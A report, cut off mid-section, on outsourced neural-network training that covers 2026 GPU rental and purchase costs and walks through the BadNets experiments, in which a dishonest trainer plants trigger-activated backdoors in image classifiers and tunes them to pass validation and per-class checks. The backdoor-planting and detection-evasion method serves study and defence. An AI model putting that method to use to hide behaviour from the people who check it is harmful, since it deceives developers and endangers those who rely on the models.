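# Outsourced deep learning: why developers without GPUs and data depend on cloud training and dataset vendors, and what that exposes them to

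## What a developer buys from others, and what it hands over

Outsourced deep learning means building a neural network with computing power, data or ready-made models that belong to someone else. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer works out from examples during training. Training takes specialised chips and a large collection of examples, and most developers (the organisations that want the network) own neither. They rent the chips (graphics processors, or GPUs), hire a company to run the training, buy the examples, or start from a network that somebody else has published. All of these save money, but they also move part of the work to a place where the developer cannot watch it.

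Many small firms now train no models themselves and instead buy finished software or pay per request to use a finished model over the internet. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* reports that 53% of AI-using EU enterprises bought ready-to-use commercial AI in 2021. Only about 8% of enterprises used AI at all that year, but 20.0% did by 2025, according to the European Data Portal. Smaller firms build less in-house. INE, Spain's statistics office, reports that the share of enterprises whose own employees developed their AI is 21.77% among those with 10 to 49 staff and 33.89% among those with 250 or more. Firms that only call a finished model have their own worries about trust, but from here on this report covers developers that train a network themselves, have one trained, or adapt one.

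### How training works

An imaginary small firm wants a classifier for wrist X-rays, a network that takes an image and outputs "fracture" or "no fracture". A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as a list of 50,176 numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for each answer, and the network outputs the more probable one. Before training, the weights are random, so the answers are worthless.

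To train the network, the firm needs labels. A label is the correct answer for an example, here a radiologist's verdict on the scan. The training program feeds the network a small batch of labelled scans and uses a loss function to measure how far the network's probabilities are from the labels. It then computes the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. The learning rate sets the size of the move. The program repeats this batch after batch, and goes through the whole collection many times. In *BadNets*, the work that first showed what a dishonest trainer could do, Gu, Liu and colleagues describe training as a search for the weights Θ that minimise the sum of L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ) over all examples, where xᵢ is an example, zᵢ its label, F the network and L the loss. No practical method finds the best Θ, but training finds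 a good one, which can differ from run to run.

Networks of this kind have millions of weights, and each training step uses all of them for every image in the batch. Most of that arithmetic is multiplications that do not depend on one another, so a GPU, which performs thousands of them at once, finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. According to Gu and colleagues, fully training an image network takes weeks on several GPUs. That figure reflects the hardware and networks of the late 2010s, so it is not a reliable basis for a budget today. GPU time is priced by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour. The next section gives current costs.

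Before training starts, the firm sets aside some labelled scans, say 1,000, as a validation set and keeps them out of training. When the finished model arrives, the firm runs it on these scans and counts the correct answers. Under the rule in Gu and colleagues, the firm accepts the model if its validation accuracy reaches a target and rejects it otherwise. The target can come from knowledge of the field, the score of a simpler model the firm trained in-house, or a service agreement with the trainer.

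The score is an estimate because it depends on which scans happened to be in the set. If the model's true accuracy is 92%, its score on 1,000 scans has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, so a score from roughly 90% to 94% would be unsurprising.

### Four arrangements

The firm can rent bare machines, log in remotely, copy its scans to them and run its own training program. The provider supplies the hardware and a connection and makes no decisions about the model, but it physically controls the disks and memory through which the scans, the program and the weights pass. Some of the program's code also comes from outside the firm. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that 90.5% used code they had written themselves and 88.8% used open-source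 code. A tampered library could change the order of the training data or the starting weights without the provider's help, although the attacker would first have to get the library onto the machine.

A managed training service takes over more of the work than a bare rental does. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) describe the usual exchange in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*. The client submits its dataset, network structure, training procedure and settings, and the server returns a model. The client never sees the training run and cannot be sure that the server used the dataset it received. For the X-ray firm, submitting the dataset also means that another company holds its scans, which are patient records. The term "outsourced training" covers both this service and bare rental, because both rely on machines or staff that the developer does not control.

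If the firm has a machine but too few scans, it can download a free collection from the web or buy examples from a data vendor, a company that sells training examples, labels or human judgements. The firm still does the training itself and can open any image. But with a hundred thousand images it will check only a sample, and inspecting a scan can't show who labelled it or how carefully.

The cheapest option is often to download a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained, perhaps on millions of ordinary photographs, and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning, or transfer learning, means further training on a smaller dataset for a new task. The firm might replace the last layer, which classified objects in photographs, with one that outputs "fracture" or "no fracture", and continue the training on a few thousand X-rays. This works because the earlier layers detect general features such as edges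 and shapes, which also appear in X-rays. Gu and colleagues report that a few hours on a single GPU can be enough for state-of-the-art results.

A downloaded model is a file from a stranger, and some file formats allow it to hold executable code. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that such files can contain malware and recommends checking them with cryptographic checksums or signatures and testing them in an isolated environment. A matching checksum proves that the file is the one its publisher posted, but not how the publisher trained the model.

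The table sets out who controls what. For bought data it assumes that the firm trains on its own machine.

| Arrangement | Data | Code | Random choices | Final weights | What the developer can still inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent bare machines | Developer | Developer, plus the libraries it installs | Developer, apart from hardware noise | Developer, on the provider's disks | The whole run: data, code, logs, intermediate weights |
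| Use a managed training service | Developer supplies it; provider decides what the run really uses | Developer specifies it; provider executes it | Provider | Provider, until delivery | The structure of the network, the delivered weights, the validation score |
| Buy or download data | Vendor or publisher | Developer | Developer | Developer | Every delivered example and the whole run, but not the origin of the examples |
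| Fine-tune a pre-trained model | Publisher for the original training, developer for the fine-tuning | Publisher, then developer | Publisher, then developer | Publisher's weights with the developer's changes on top | The downloaded file, the fine-tuning run, the validation score |

The column on random choices covers steps such as shuffling the training examples and, in many training programs, flipping or cropping images at random so that the network sees more variety (data augmentation). The hardware also adds small rounding differences. Even when training is done honestly, two runs on the same data therefore end with different weights, so the developer has no single correct result to compare with the model it received. Whoever makes the random choices can also use them to tamper with the model. Jia and colleagues point to earlier work in which an attacker planted hidden behaviour in a model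 just by reordering the training examples, all of which were genuine.

Real projects combine these arrangements. The X-ray firm, for example, might fine-tune a downloaded model with bought labels on a rented machine, and would then depend on three suppliers. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties and only 24.3% used no third-party models. Of the respondents, 34% worked in companies with fewer than 50 employees, but the survey found no significant link between company size and the use of pre-trained models. The answers come mostly from Europe and North America and date from spring and summer 2023, so the shares may have changed since.

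### Poisoned data, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into the training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. In a crude attack, the attacker relabels a large share of the fracture images as healthy wrists, and the model performs badly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that ordinary performance figures usually reveal this kind of attack. The X-ray firm would see a poor validation score and send the model back.

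A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has prepared, is harder to notice. The feature that sets it off, such as a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a text, is called the trigger. Suppose someone who files false injury claims wants healthy wrists to pass for broken ones. He takes some scans without a fracture, adds a small white square in one corner, labels them "fracture" and gets them into the training data. The network learns to read wrists from the other scans, but it also learns from his that the square means "fracture". On scans without the square, it performs as well as a model trained without his scans. None of the firm's 1,000 validation scans has the square, so the validation score cannot reveal the backdoor, and a larger validation set from the same source would not help.

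The attacker must influence the training and later get an image with the trigger to the working model. Among the respondents surveyed by Grosse and colleagues, 6.6% reported that outsiders could access their training data, and 4.7% reported that outsiders could both access the data and submit inputs. These shares are small, but respondents could report only the access they knew of. Even among those who kept their training data closed to outsiders, 17.4% had taken more than half of it from public sources.

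How much an attacker can do depends on what he can change. A dataset-level attacker can change some training examples but not the training procedure. He could be a dishonest data vendor, someone who breaks into a careless vendor's systems, or a stranger who edits a web page that a free dataset draws on. Sometimes he cannot choose the labels. If the X-ray firm buys unlabelled scans and has its own radiologists label them, the attacker must rely on doctored images with correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks typically need more poisoned examples to succeed.

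A training-level attacker runs the training and can change data, settings, random choices and weights. Gu and colleagues let their attacker add examples, alter the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. He cannot change the structure of the network, because the developer specified it and would notice. Jia and colleagues add that he can use as much poisoned data as he likes, since he never has to show it to anyone. This defeats defences that search the training data for suspicious examples, because the developer would be searching its own clean copy while the provider had trained on another.

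A dishonest publisher of a pre-trained model is also a training-level attacker. The attack is harder because the backdoor has to survive the developer's fine-tuning, but the publisher may also get to choose the network's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* considers a developer who keeps only the architecture, discarding every supplied weight and retraining from scratch. This removes anything hidden in the weights, but the developer still relies on the attacker's design.

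### Credence goods and hidden action

*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, distinguishes goods that a buyer can judge before purchase, such as clothes, from goods that reveal their quality in use, such as wine. With a credence good, the buyer cannot fully judge the quality even after receiving it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car mechanic, who knows better than the customer which repair the car needs. A trained model is partly a credence good, because its accuracy on ordinary inputs is easy to test but the absence of hidden behaviour is not. The buyer also sees the result but not the effort behind it, a problem economists call hidden action. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) imagines a hospital that buys a triage classifier from a provider who can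 quietly save money by labelling only part of the data or buying cheap labels. If the model scores 74%, the hospital cannot tell whether the provider worked hard and had bad luck with the sample or did little. It may not even know whether 74% is a poor score, because the best achievable accuracy is also unknown, which *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (2023) calls hidden state. A contract that pays by measured accuracy gives a lazy provider a reason to work, but it does not deter a malicious one from adding a backdoor, because the backdoored model earns the same score and the same fee.

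## Renting GPUs or buying them: the sums at 2026 prices

A developer that trains its models on its own chips doesn't need to trust a cloud provider. Few small developers train this way, mainly because a chip costs the same to buy whether it is used all year or for three weeks. The sums below use Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU whose hourly rent is the usual benchmark in the rental market.

### The break-even point

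Let P be the purchase price of one chip, r the rent per GPU-hour, and o the owner's running cost per GPU-hour, which covers electricity, cooling, space and repairs. After h hours of use, the owner has spent P + oh and the renter has spent rh. If r is greater than o, the totals are equal at h = P/(r − o), and owning is cheaper after that. Otherwise, renting is always cheaper.

If a GPU costs $30,000 to buy and $0.50 an hour to run, and renting one costs $2.74 an hour, owning it saves $2.24 an hour. The purchase then pays off after about 13,400 hours, or roughly 18 months of continuous use.

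A firm that needs eight chips for 500 hours a year uses 4,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $11,000 to rent. Buying the chips would cost $240,000, and at 500 hours a year each would take 27 years to break even. If the firm borrowed the money at 10%, the first year's interest would be $24,000, more than twice the rent. The X-ray firm of the previous section, which fine-tunes a downloaded model for perhaps five hours on a single GPU, would pay about $14 in rent.

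The rent in this example is an average of completed rentals in mid-October 2026. The purchase price is less certain because Nvidia publishes no list price for its data-centre GPUs. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives $25,000 to $35,000 for a single card, based on resellers' listings in July 2026. ZenoCloud's *NVIDIA H100 Price in India (2026)* (2026) cites a global range of $25,000 to $40,000. Neither company is an ideal source, since both rent out GPUs and gain when buying looks expensive, but $30,000 falls within both ranges.

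Mint's newspaper report *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* gives industry estimates of ₹150,000 to ₹200,000 a month for powering and cooling an eight-chip H100 server. At the October 2026 exchange rate of ₹96.73 to the dollar, that is $0.27 to $0.35 per GPU-hour if the server runs constantly. A running-cost allowance of $0.50 per GPU-hour therefore leaves only about $850 to $1,400 a month for space, repairs and staff. Paying a further $4,000 a month for part of an engineer's time adds $0.68 per GPU-hour and raises the break-even to about 19,300 hours.

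### Servers, idle time and resale

A GPU card can't train anything without a server that has processors, memory, disks and a network connection. ZenoCloud prices a complete eight-chip H100 system at ₹25 million to ₹40 million, or about $258,000 to $414,000. If the system costs $320,000, P is $40,000 per chip and the break-even rises to 17,900 hours, just over two years of constant use.

The buyer may not know the price P when it signs the order. According to Al Bayan (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, server makers such as Dell and Lenovo have been asking for 25% to 30% more on delivery than buyers agreed to months earlier, and up to 45% more in some cases. The article relies on unnamed people in the trade, and the buyers it names are large trading firms, which can absorb such a rise more easily than a start-up can. A 30% increase on the $320,000 system would raise the break-even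 point to 23,200 hours.

Idle time matters more than any of this. At the original $30,000, a chip in use 60% of the time takes two and a half years to pay off, and one in use a quarter of the time takes six. Spheron puts the threshold for buying at roughly 60% use, sustained over several years. The formula also slightly understates the payback time for occasional users, because it counts o only for hours of use, whereas rack space and staff cost money even when the chips are idle.

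If the owner can sell the chip for S at the end, they need to recover only P − S, so the break-even falls to (P − S)/(r − o) hours. ZenoCloud cites a tracker of second-hand prices that forecasts that a card now worth $30,000 will sell for $10,000 to $15,000 within 18 months. On that forecast, the owner would have to use the card for 6,700 to 8,900 hours in those 18 months, or 51% to 68% of the time, to break even.

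The forecast may be too pessimistic. An analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported by Asianet Newsable, found that 2026 rents for every GPU model it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than they would be if the chips lost value evenly over six years. The analysis covers rents rather than sale prices, but a chip that rents for more should also sell for more. If the card did lose value evenly over six years, it would still be worth $22,500 after 18 months, and using it for a quarter of that time would justify buying it. Even then, the firm with 500 hours of work a year would do better to rent, because its eight chips would lose $60,000 of value in 18 months, while renting would cost about $16,000.

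### Why a provider can do it more cheaply

A provider buys the same chips at similar or slightly better prices, but it can rent them out at a profit because it keeps them busy. Suppose 100 firms each need an eight-chip server for 500 hours a year, at independent times. On average, 5.7 of them are training at any moment, and the binomial distribution gives a more than 99% chance that no more than twelve are. Twelve servers can therefore do the work of the 100 that the firms would have bought separately.

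Ashish Taneja of the Indian venture fund growX told Rediff (*GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind*, 2026) that computing can take half or more of a funding round at a company training its own foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt), compared with 10% to 20% at a company building applications. He advises most application companies to rent, because chips bought early tie up capital and may be out of date before the product has found customers. Many start-ups also receive free cloud credits, which they can spend on renting GPUs but not on buying them. Kushal Bhagia, another investor, told Mint that, as a rule of thumb, a company moves to dedicated rented GPUs at $10 million to $20 million of annual recurring revenue, and buying makes sense only past $50 million to $100 million.

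Buyers also need a building that can power and cool the GPUs. The fastest version of the H100 draws up to 700 watts, so eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server, and nearly all of that becomes heat. ZenoCloud cites one Indian price guide that puts cooling for an installation with several GPUs at ₹1.5 million to ₹10 million (about $15,500 to $103,000) and networking at ₹5 million or more. Someone must also keep the drivers and firmware up to date and replace failed parts.

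Networking is expensive because large training jobs need groups of chips working together. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, and two of them do not automatically pool theirs. The training program has to split a model that is too large for one chip across several, which then exchange intermediate results throughout the run. Within a server, Nvidia's NVLink connection carries up to 900 gigabytes a second between chips. On an ordinary office network, which is far slower, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data.

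Renters may also have to take GPUs in groups. According to Spheron, CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud, rents H100s on demand only in sets of eight, at $49.24 an hour per set. The X-ray firm's five-hour job needs only one chip but would cost about $246 there. The smallest unit on sale can therefore matter more to a small customer than the hourly rate per chip.

### Rental prices, 2017 to December 2026

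Pooling works badly when everyone wants a machine in the same week. Gu and colleagues report that two days before the 2017 submission deadline for NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, an Amazon EC2 machine with 16 GPUs reached the maximum possible price of $144 an hour. That was $9 per GPU-hour for chips much slower than an H100.

Figures for H100 rental prices measure different things and are often mixed up in headlines. An advertised price is the hourly rate a provider posts for on-demand rental, which requires no commitment. A transaction price is the average customers paid in completed rentals. A contract price applies to a term of months or years, and the customer pays it even for hours when the chip is idle. Interfax (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that the vast majority of computing deals are private.

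The longest price series comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys providers and buyers every month. The firm also sells price data and helps customers find GPUs, so it has a stake in this market. Its index, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, blends posted prices with contract surveys. The index for the H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. Prices for one-year contracts also fell, from a range centred on about $3.05 in early 2023 to one centred on $1.70 in October 2025.

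SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most of the trade had expected prices to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Demand for running finished models grew quickly, and memory prices rose several-fold. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had gone up, so some operators delayed or abandoned new installations.

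The composite index fell only from $2.84 to $2.80 over the same months. SemiAnalysis explains that providers change their posted hourly rates only occasionally, so a shortage first appears as a lack of available machines. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026, which a developer could not have seen from the advertised rates alone.

Published measures of hourly H100 rental prices differed in autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals on 16 October, up 4.6% in 30 days, and a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised rates that week, from 36 listings by 34 providers. The two samples differ, so the $0.79 gap does not measure a discount. SemiAnalysis' composite stood at $2.82 in mid-November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the "implied" H100 rent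 at $2.95 on 28 November, but it does not identify the series, so the difference between $2.74 and $2.95 cannot be read as an 8% rise. S&P Global Energy has since introduced daily price assessments under its Platts brand, with separate figures for on-demand use and for cheaper interruptible use, which the provider can cut off. These should make later comparisons easier.

Sellers report steeper rises. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that multi-year renewals for the H100's generation of chips had reached up to twice the original rent, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). In Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, the cloud company IREN similarly reports contracting H100s at double the original price. Both companies were describing their best deals to investors. In the broader data that Andreessen Horowitz used, H100 rents have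 risen 35% since January 2026, and rents for the H200, a version with more memory, have risen 160%.

The break-even depends heavily on the rental price the developer would otherwise pay. The table keeps P at $30,000 and o at $0.50. The Amazon and Azure rates are list prices from Spheron's comparison.

| Rent for one H100 | $ per GPU-hour | Break-even, hours | Years of constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
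| One-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | 25,000 | 2.9 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | 16,200 | 1.9 |
| Completed rentals, 16 October 2026 | 2.74 | 13,400 | 1.5 |
| Median advertised rate, 12–18 October 2026 | 3.53 | 9,900 | 1.1 |
| Amazon, on demand, October 2026 | 6.88 | 4,700 | 0.5 |
| Microsoft Azure, on demand, July 2026 | 12.29 | 2,500 | 0.3 |

A company that keeps its GPUs busy and pays Azure's list price would recover the purchase cost in under four months by buying GPUs instead of renting them. But hardly any such company pays list price, because constant use earns a contract rate. Spheron warns that storage and charges for moving data out add 5% to 15% to bills from the largest clouds.

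Mint's on-demand rental price of ₹379 to ₹596 an hour, or about $3.90 to $6.20, is almost certainly for a single H100 GPU, though its wording suggests a whole server. The article gives the price of an eight-GPU server and, in the next sentence, the hourly price of renting "one". If that meant the server, each GPU would cost ₹47 to ₹75 an hour, or less than a dollar. Other sources give much higher prices. ZenoCloud, which Mint cites for the purchase price, found on-demand rates of ₹256 to ₹395 per GPU at Indian clouds. *Rent NVIDIA H100 GPU*, the price page of the provider E2E Networks, lists rates from ₹362 per GPU. Sheetal Lalwani of the payments company Juspay told Rediff that an eight-GPU machine rents for ₹2.5 million to ₹3.5 million a month, or ₹428 to ₹599 per GPU per hour.

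### The move to three-year contracts

Cloud providers with more customers than chips prefer customers who commit to longer contracts. SemiAnalysis reports that most large GPU cloud providers want at least a one-year term and prefer two or three, typically with about 25% paid in advance. Karan Kirpalani of Neysa, a cloud provider in Mumbai, told Mint that two years ago most of his clients wanted contracts of six to twelve months, and that some now sign for at least three years. He said customers renewing one-year H100 contracts face price increases of 50% to 70%.

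A long contract protects the customer from further price rises and from being turned away. It suits a company that runs its model for paying users all day, but not one that trains only occasionally. Eight H100s on a one-year contract at $2.35 cost about $165,000, fifteen times what the firm with 500 hours of work would pay for those hours at the October transaction price. A three-year contract can cost about as much as buying the hardware. One Indian cloud in ZenoCloud's comparison sells a 36-month plan at ₹160,054 a month per GPU. Eight of these come to ₹46 million (about $477,000), more than the top price ZenoCloud gives for the server itself. The provider still owns the chips after three years, but the rent includes power, cooling and space, so buying is not necessarily cheaper.

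The customer also takes on the risk that prices fall. One-year rents dropped by more than 40% between early 2023 and October 2025, so a firm that fixed its rate for three years in early 2023 would have ended up paying well above the market rate. But longer terms tend to cost less per hour. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000* (2026) gives a Chinese five-year quote of 84,000 yuan a month, or about 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, slightly below the 87,000 yuan a month quoted for one year on a machine of the same size.

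Rahul Agarwalla of SenseAI Ventures told Rediff that three-year commitments are the better way to get capacity, but that a young company can't easily predict how much it will need. Will Poole of Capria Ventures sees no reason for forward contracts while models change every week, and advises founders to buy computing on demand. His advice works only if on-demand chips are available. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out completely, and some of the largest GPU clouds no longer sold single servers. AI laboratories were renewing their contracts on older chips, which kept those chips off the market.

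### What small developers can get instead

The founders and investors Rediff interviewed described waits of three to four months for GPUs, and Lalwani reported commitments of three to six months. Gokul N A of the robotics company CynLr said of an ordered card, "The whole team waits with it." These accounts indicate that having the money is no longer enough to get a GPU quickly. But they come from a handful of people in India, several of them with money to spend, and don't establish how much computing a typical start-up or university group has.

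Developers who use a managed service don't have to reserve a machine. Google sold managed training in 2017, as Gu and colleagues note. Managed fine-tuning works the same way but starts from a pre-trained model, so the developer needs neither a GPU cluster nor the staff to run one. Companies can also use managed services to run models. Mint reports that Arrowhead, a Bengaluru company that makes voice-calling software, first ran its fine-tuned models on a managed GPU platform that charged only for use, which was cheaper at low volume. Once calls kept the chips busy around the clock, Arrowhead switched to dedicated GPUs at a fixed monthly rate. It expects buying to be cheaper still at a much larger scale.

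GPU marketplaces offer lower prices. On Vast.ai, and on the Community Cloud of the American company Runpod, private hosts list their own machines and the marketplace handles booking and payment. In October 2026 Runpod charged $2.69 an hour for the faster type of H100 on its Community Cloud and $3.99 on its Secure Cloud, according to Spheron. The firm with 4,000 GPU-hours of work would save $5,200 a year by choosing the private hosts. These offers are easy to find. On 3 December, 53 of the 82 listings on the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* were for interruptible and community machines. Low rates can rise quickly, though. Hyperbolic, another cheap provider in Spheron's comparison, raised its H100 rate from $1.50 to $3.19 within ten weeks. A developer that checks a run by repeating part of it elsewhere has to pay for those hours too.

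Governments also subsidise computing. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource for researchers in January 2024, and the European Union's AI Factories give start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers. India's programme is open to start-ups, small firms, researchers and universities. Singh, in *India's AI compute race*, reports more than 38,000 GPUs at about ₹65 ($0.67) per GPU-hour, so 4,000 hours cost less than $2,700. Comparing this rate with H100 rents probably overstates the saving, because the pool seems to include cheaper chips. In May 2025, Hindustan Times' *AI mission crosses 34K GPU capacity* gave the average market rate for a GPU-hour as only ₹115, far below any Indian on-demand H100 price above.

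Applicants must show they are eligible and say how many hours they need, and larger requests get extra review. Omprakash Subbarao of FSID CORE, an arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that serving applicants in order of arrival could favour institutions that already have staff to write proposals. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India wants the subsidised chips to go to a few strong players, because scale matters so much in training the largest models. That may make sense for a national language model, but it would leave the X-ray firm renting at market prices. Some companies can't use the pool at any price. CynLr needs its chips wired directly to its robots, and the defence company Armory can't put its work on shared servers.

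Most of the subsidised chips are in private data centres. Hindustan Times reports that the Indian government chose to pay private providers a 40% subsidy because building its own data centres would have taken longer. One of those providers, Yotta, supplied nearly 17,000 of the 34,333 GPUs in mid-2025, according to Mint's *Homegrown cloud firms surge on AI infrastructure boom*. A developer on the public scheme therefore trains on a company's machines, as it would on a marketplace or with a managed service, and may have less choice of company.

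Scarcity could push buyers towards providers they know less about. Runpod (2026) said that AI teams "took capacity wherever they could find it", but it was announcing software that manages GPUs spread over several clouds, so its account is partly advertising. SemiAnalysis heard of customers subletting parts of their rented clusters. A firm that rents from such a customer depends on both that customer and the owner of the machines, and may not know who the owner is. Both accounts are anecdotal, and neither shows how many buyers switched providers or how carefully they checked the new ones. Customer numbers by provider from before and after on-demand machines sold out in February 2026 would be better evidence of a shift.

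## Hiring someone to train the model: the BadNets experiments

A developer that outsources training sends the trainer a network structure and a dataset, and gets back a file of weights. Most earlier research on poisoned data had assumed that an attacker could add a limited share of examples but could not change the training procedure. Gu and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2017 because deep learning had become so expensive that people were paying others to do it, and a hired trainer controls the whole process. They called a network that a dishonest trainer has backdoored a BadNet. They published a longer version in 2019.

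### The acceptance test

F is the network's structure, and Θ′ is the set of weights the trainer returns. The developer accepts the model if A(F, Θ′) ≥ a\*, where A is the share of correct answers on the validation set and a\* is the target accuracy.

The attacker wants weights that pass this test but give a different answer from an honestly trained network whenever the input contains the trigger. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the answer, for example "speed limit" for every stop sign with a certain sticker. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do.

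These two aims hardly conflict. Suppose a share q of the validation images contain the trigger, and the network's accuracy is c on clean images and b on images with the trigger. Its score is then (1 − q)c + qb. The attacker wants b to be low, but the developer doesn't know the trigger, so the validation images almost certainly don't contain it. In that case q is zero and the score is c. Even if one X-ray in a hundred contained the trigger and the network got all of those wrong, 92% accuracy on clean images would only drop to a score of about 91%. On 1,000 scans, chance alone often produces a difference that large.

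The trainer never sees the validation set and doesn't need to, since any network that reads new clean images well will pass.

It was less obvious that one network could both classify inputs and detect the trigger. An attacker who could change the network's structure could add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the first network's output whenever the trigger was present. But the developer specified the structure and would notice the extra parts. Gu and colleagues therefore tested whether training could add trigger detection to the original structure by changing only the weights.

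### Handwritten digits

Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors called filters across the image, followed by two ordinary layers. When trained honestly, it identified 99.5% of the digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels there. That corner is dark in all the original images, so no genuine digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

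To plant the backdoor, the researchers picked training images at random, added the trigger to copies of them, and gave the copies the labels the attacker wanted. They then trained the network on the originals and the copies together. In some runs they had to change the learning rate or the batch size before the training converged, which a hired trainer can do but a data vendor can't.

In the single-target attacks, the researchers trained the network to read one digit as another whenever the trigger was present, and they tried all 90 combinations. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honestly trained network's, and sometimes slightly lower. On images with the trigger, the network failed to give the attacker's answer at most 0.09% of the time, with the highest failure rate when the attacker wanted a 1 read as a 5. For the X-ray firm, an increase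 of 0.17 points would mean fewer than two extra errors in its 1,000 validation scans.

A harder version of the attack raised the label of every marked digit by one, so that the network read a 3 with the trigger as a 4. The network had to learn a second label for each digit. It misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor, and failed to give the attacker's label on 0.56% of marked images.

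Gu and colleagues tested training sets in which 10%, 33% and 50% of the images were backdoored. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error on clean images, and 10% was enough for the backdoor to work. A hired trainer never has to show anyone the data, but a data vendor would struggle to hide that many doctored images from a customer who looks through a sample. The experiment does not show how small the share could be and still work, which matters more for an attacker who can only slip examples into somebody else's dataset.

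### Road signs

The second experiment used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The dataset had 8,612 images of American roads. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The dataset recorded where each sign was, so the researchers could position the trigger and scale it to the sign, though they did not adjust it for the sign's angle.

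They trained one network per trigger to read marked stop signs as speed limits. The table gives the results in per cent.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs read correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limits read correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs read correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
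| Marked stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

A developer with an overall accuracy target of 87% would have accepted all three backdoored networks. The one with the flower trigger has a slightly higher average than the network without a backdoor. The one with the bomb trigger has an average 2.9 points lower than the network without a backdoor, and its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs is 12 points lower, at 76.3% instead of 88.3%. A developer who checked each class separately would have wanted an explanation for that drop.

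A developer that required 85% accuracy in every class would have accepted the honest network and rejected all three BadNets, but it is easy to choose that threshold after seeing the honest network's results. A developer that has only the delivered model can't tell whether a low score on speed-limit signs means the model was tampered with or those signs are just harder to read. It could pay another provider to repeat the training for comparison, but that roughly doubles the bill. The trainer can also run the per-class test before delivery and keep adjusting the training or trying different triggers until nothing stands out. Per-class scores take almost no computation, so a developer should always ask for them, but they are more likely to catch a careless attacker than one who takes these steps.

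The researchers also trained networks to give any wrong answer when a trigger was present. With the yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network classified only 1.3% of marked signs correctly. The honestly trained network classified 82.0% of marked signs correctly, down from 90.0% of clean ones, so the sticker itself causes some of the errors and the backdoor causes the rest. On clean signs, the backdoored network scored 86.4%, 3.6 points below the honestly trained one.

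All of these triggers were digital edits to photographs. To test a physical one, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the backdoor was not limited to the exact pixels used in training, though one photograph can't show how often it would work from a moving car, in the rain or at an angle.

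Stickers can also fool honestly trained networks, but the attacker has to search for a pattern that works, and it may look odd. An attacker who trains the network can choose an inconspicuous one.

The researchers then looked inside the networks for traces of the backdoor. In the digit network, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the road-sign network, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues suggested that a developer might look for parts of a network that stay inactive throughout validation. However, they found these neurons by comparing clean images with marked ones, which a developer does not have.

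### Retraining the network on Swedish signs

The third experiment tested whether fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data removes a backdoor planted by its publisher. The attacker trains a backdoored network on American signs and posts it online. A developer downloads it and retrains it on clean Swedish signs, which fall into five classes instead of three. Following common practice, the developer keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and trains only the last three layers from scratch.

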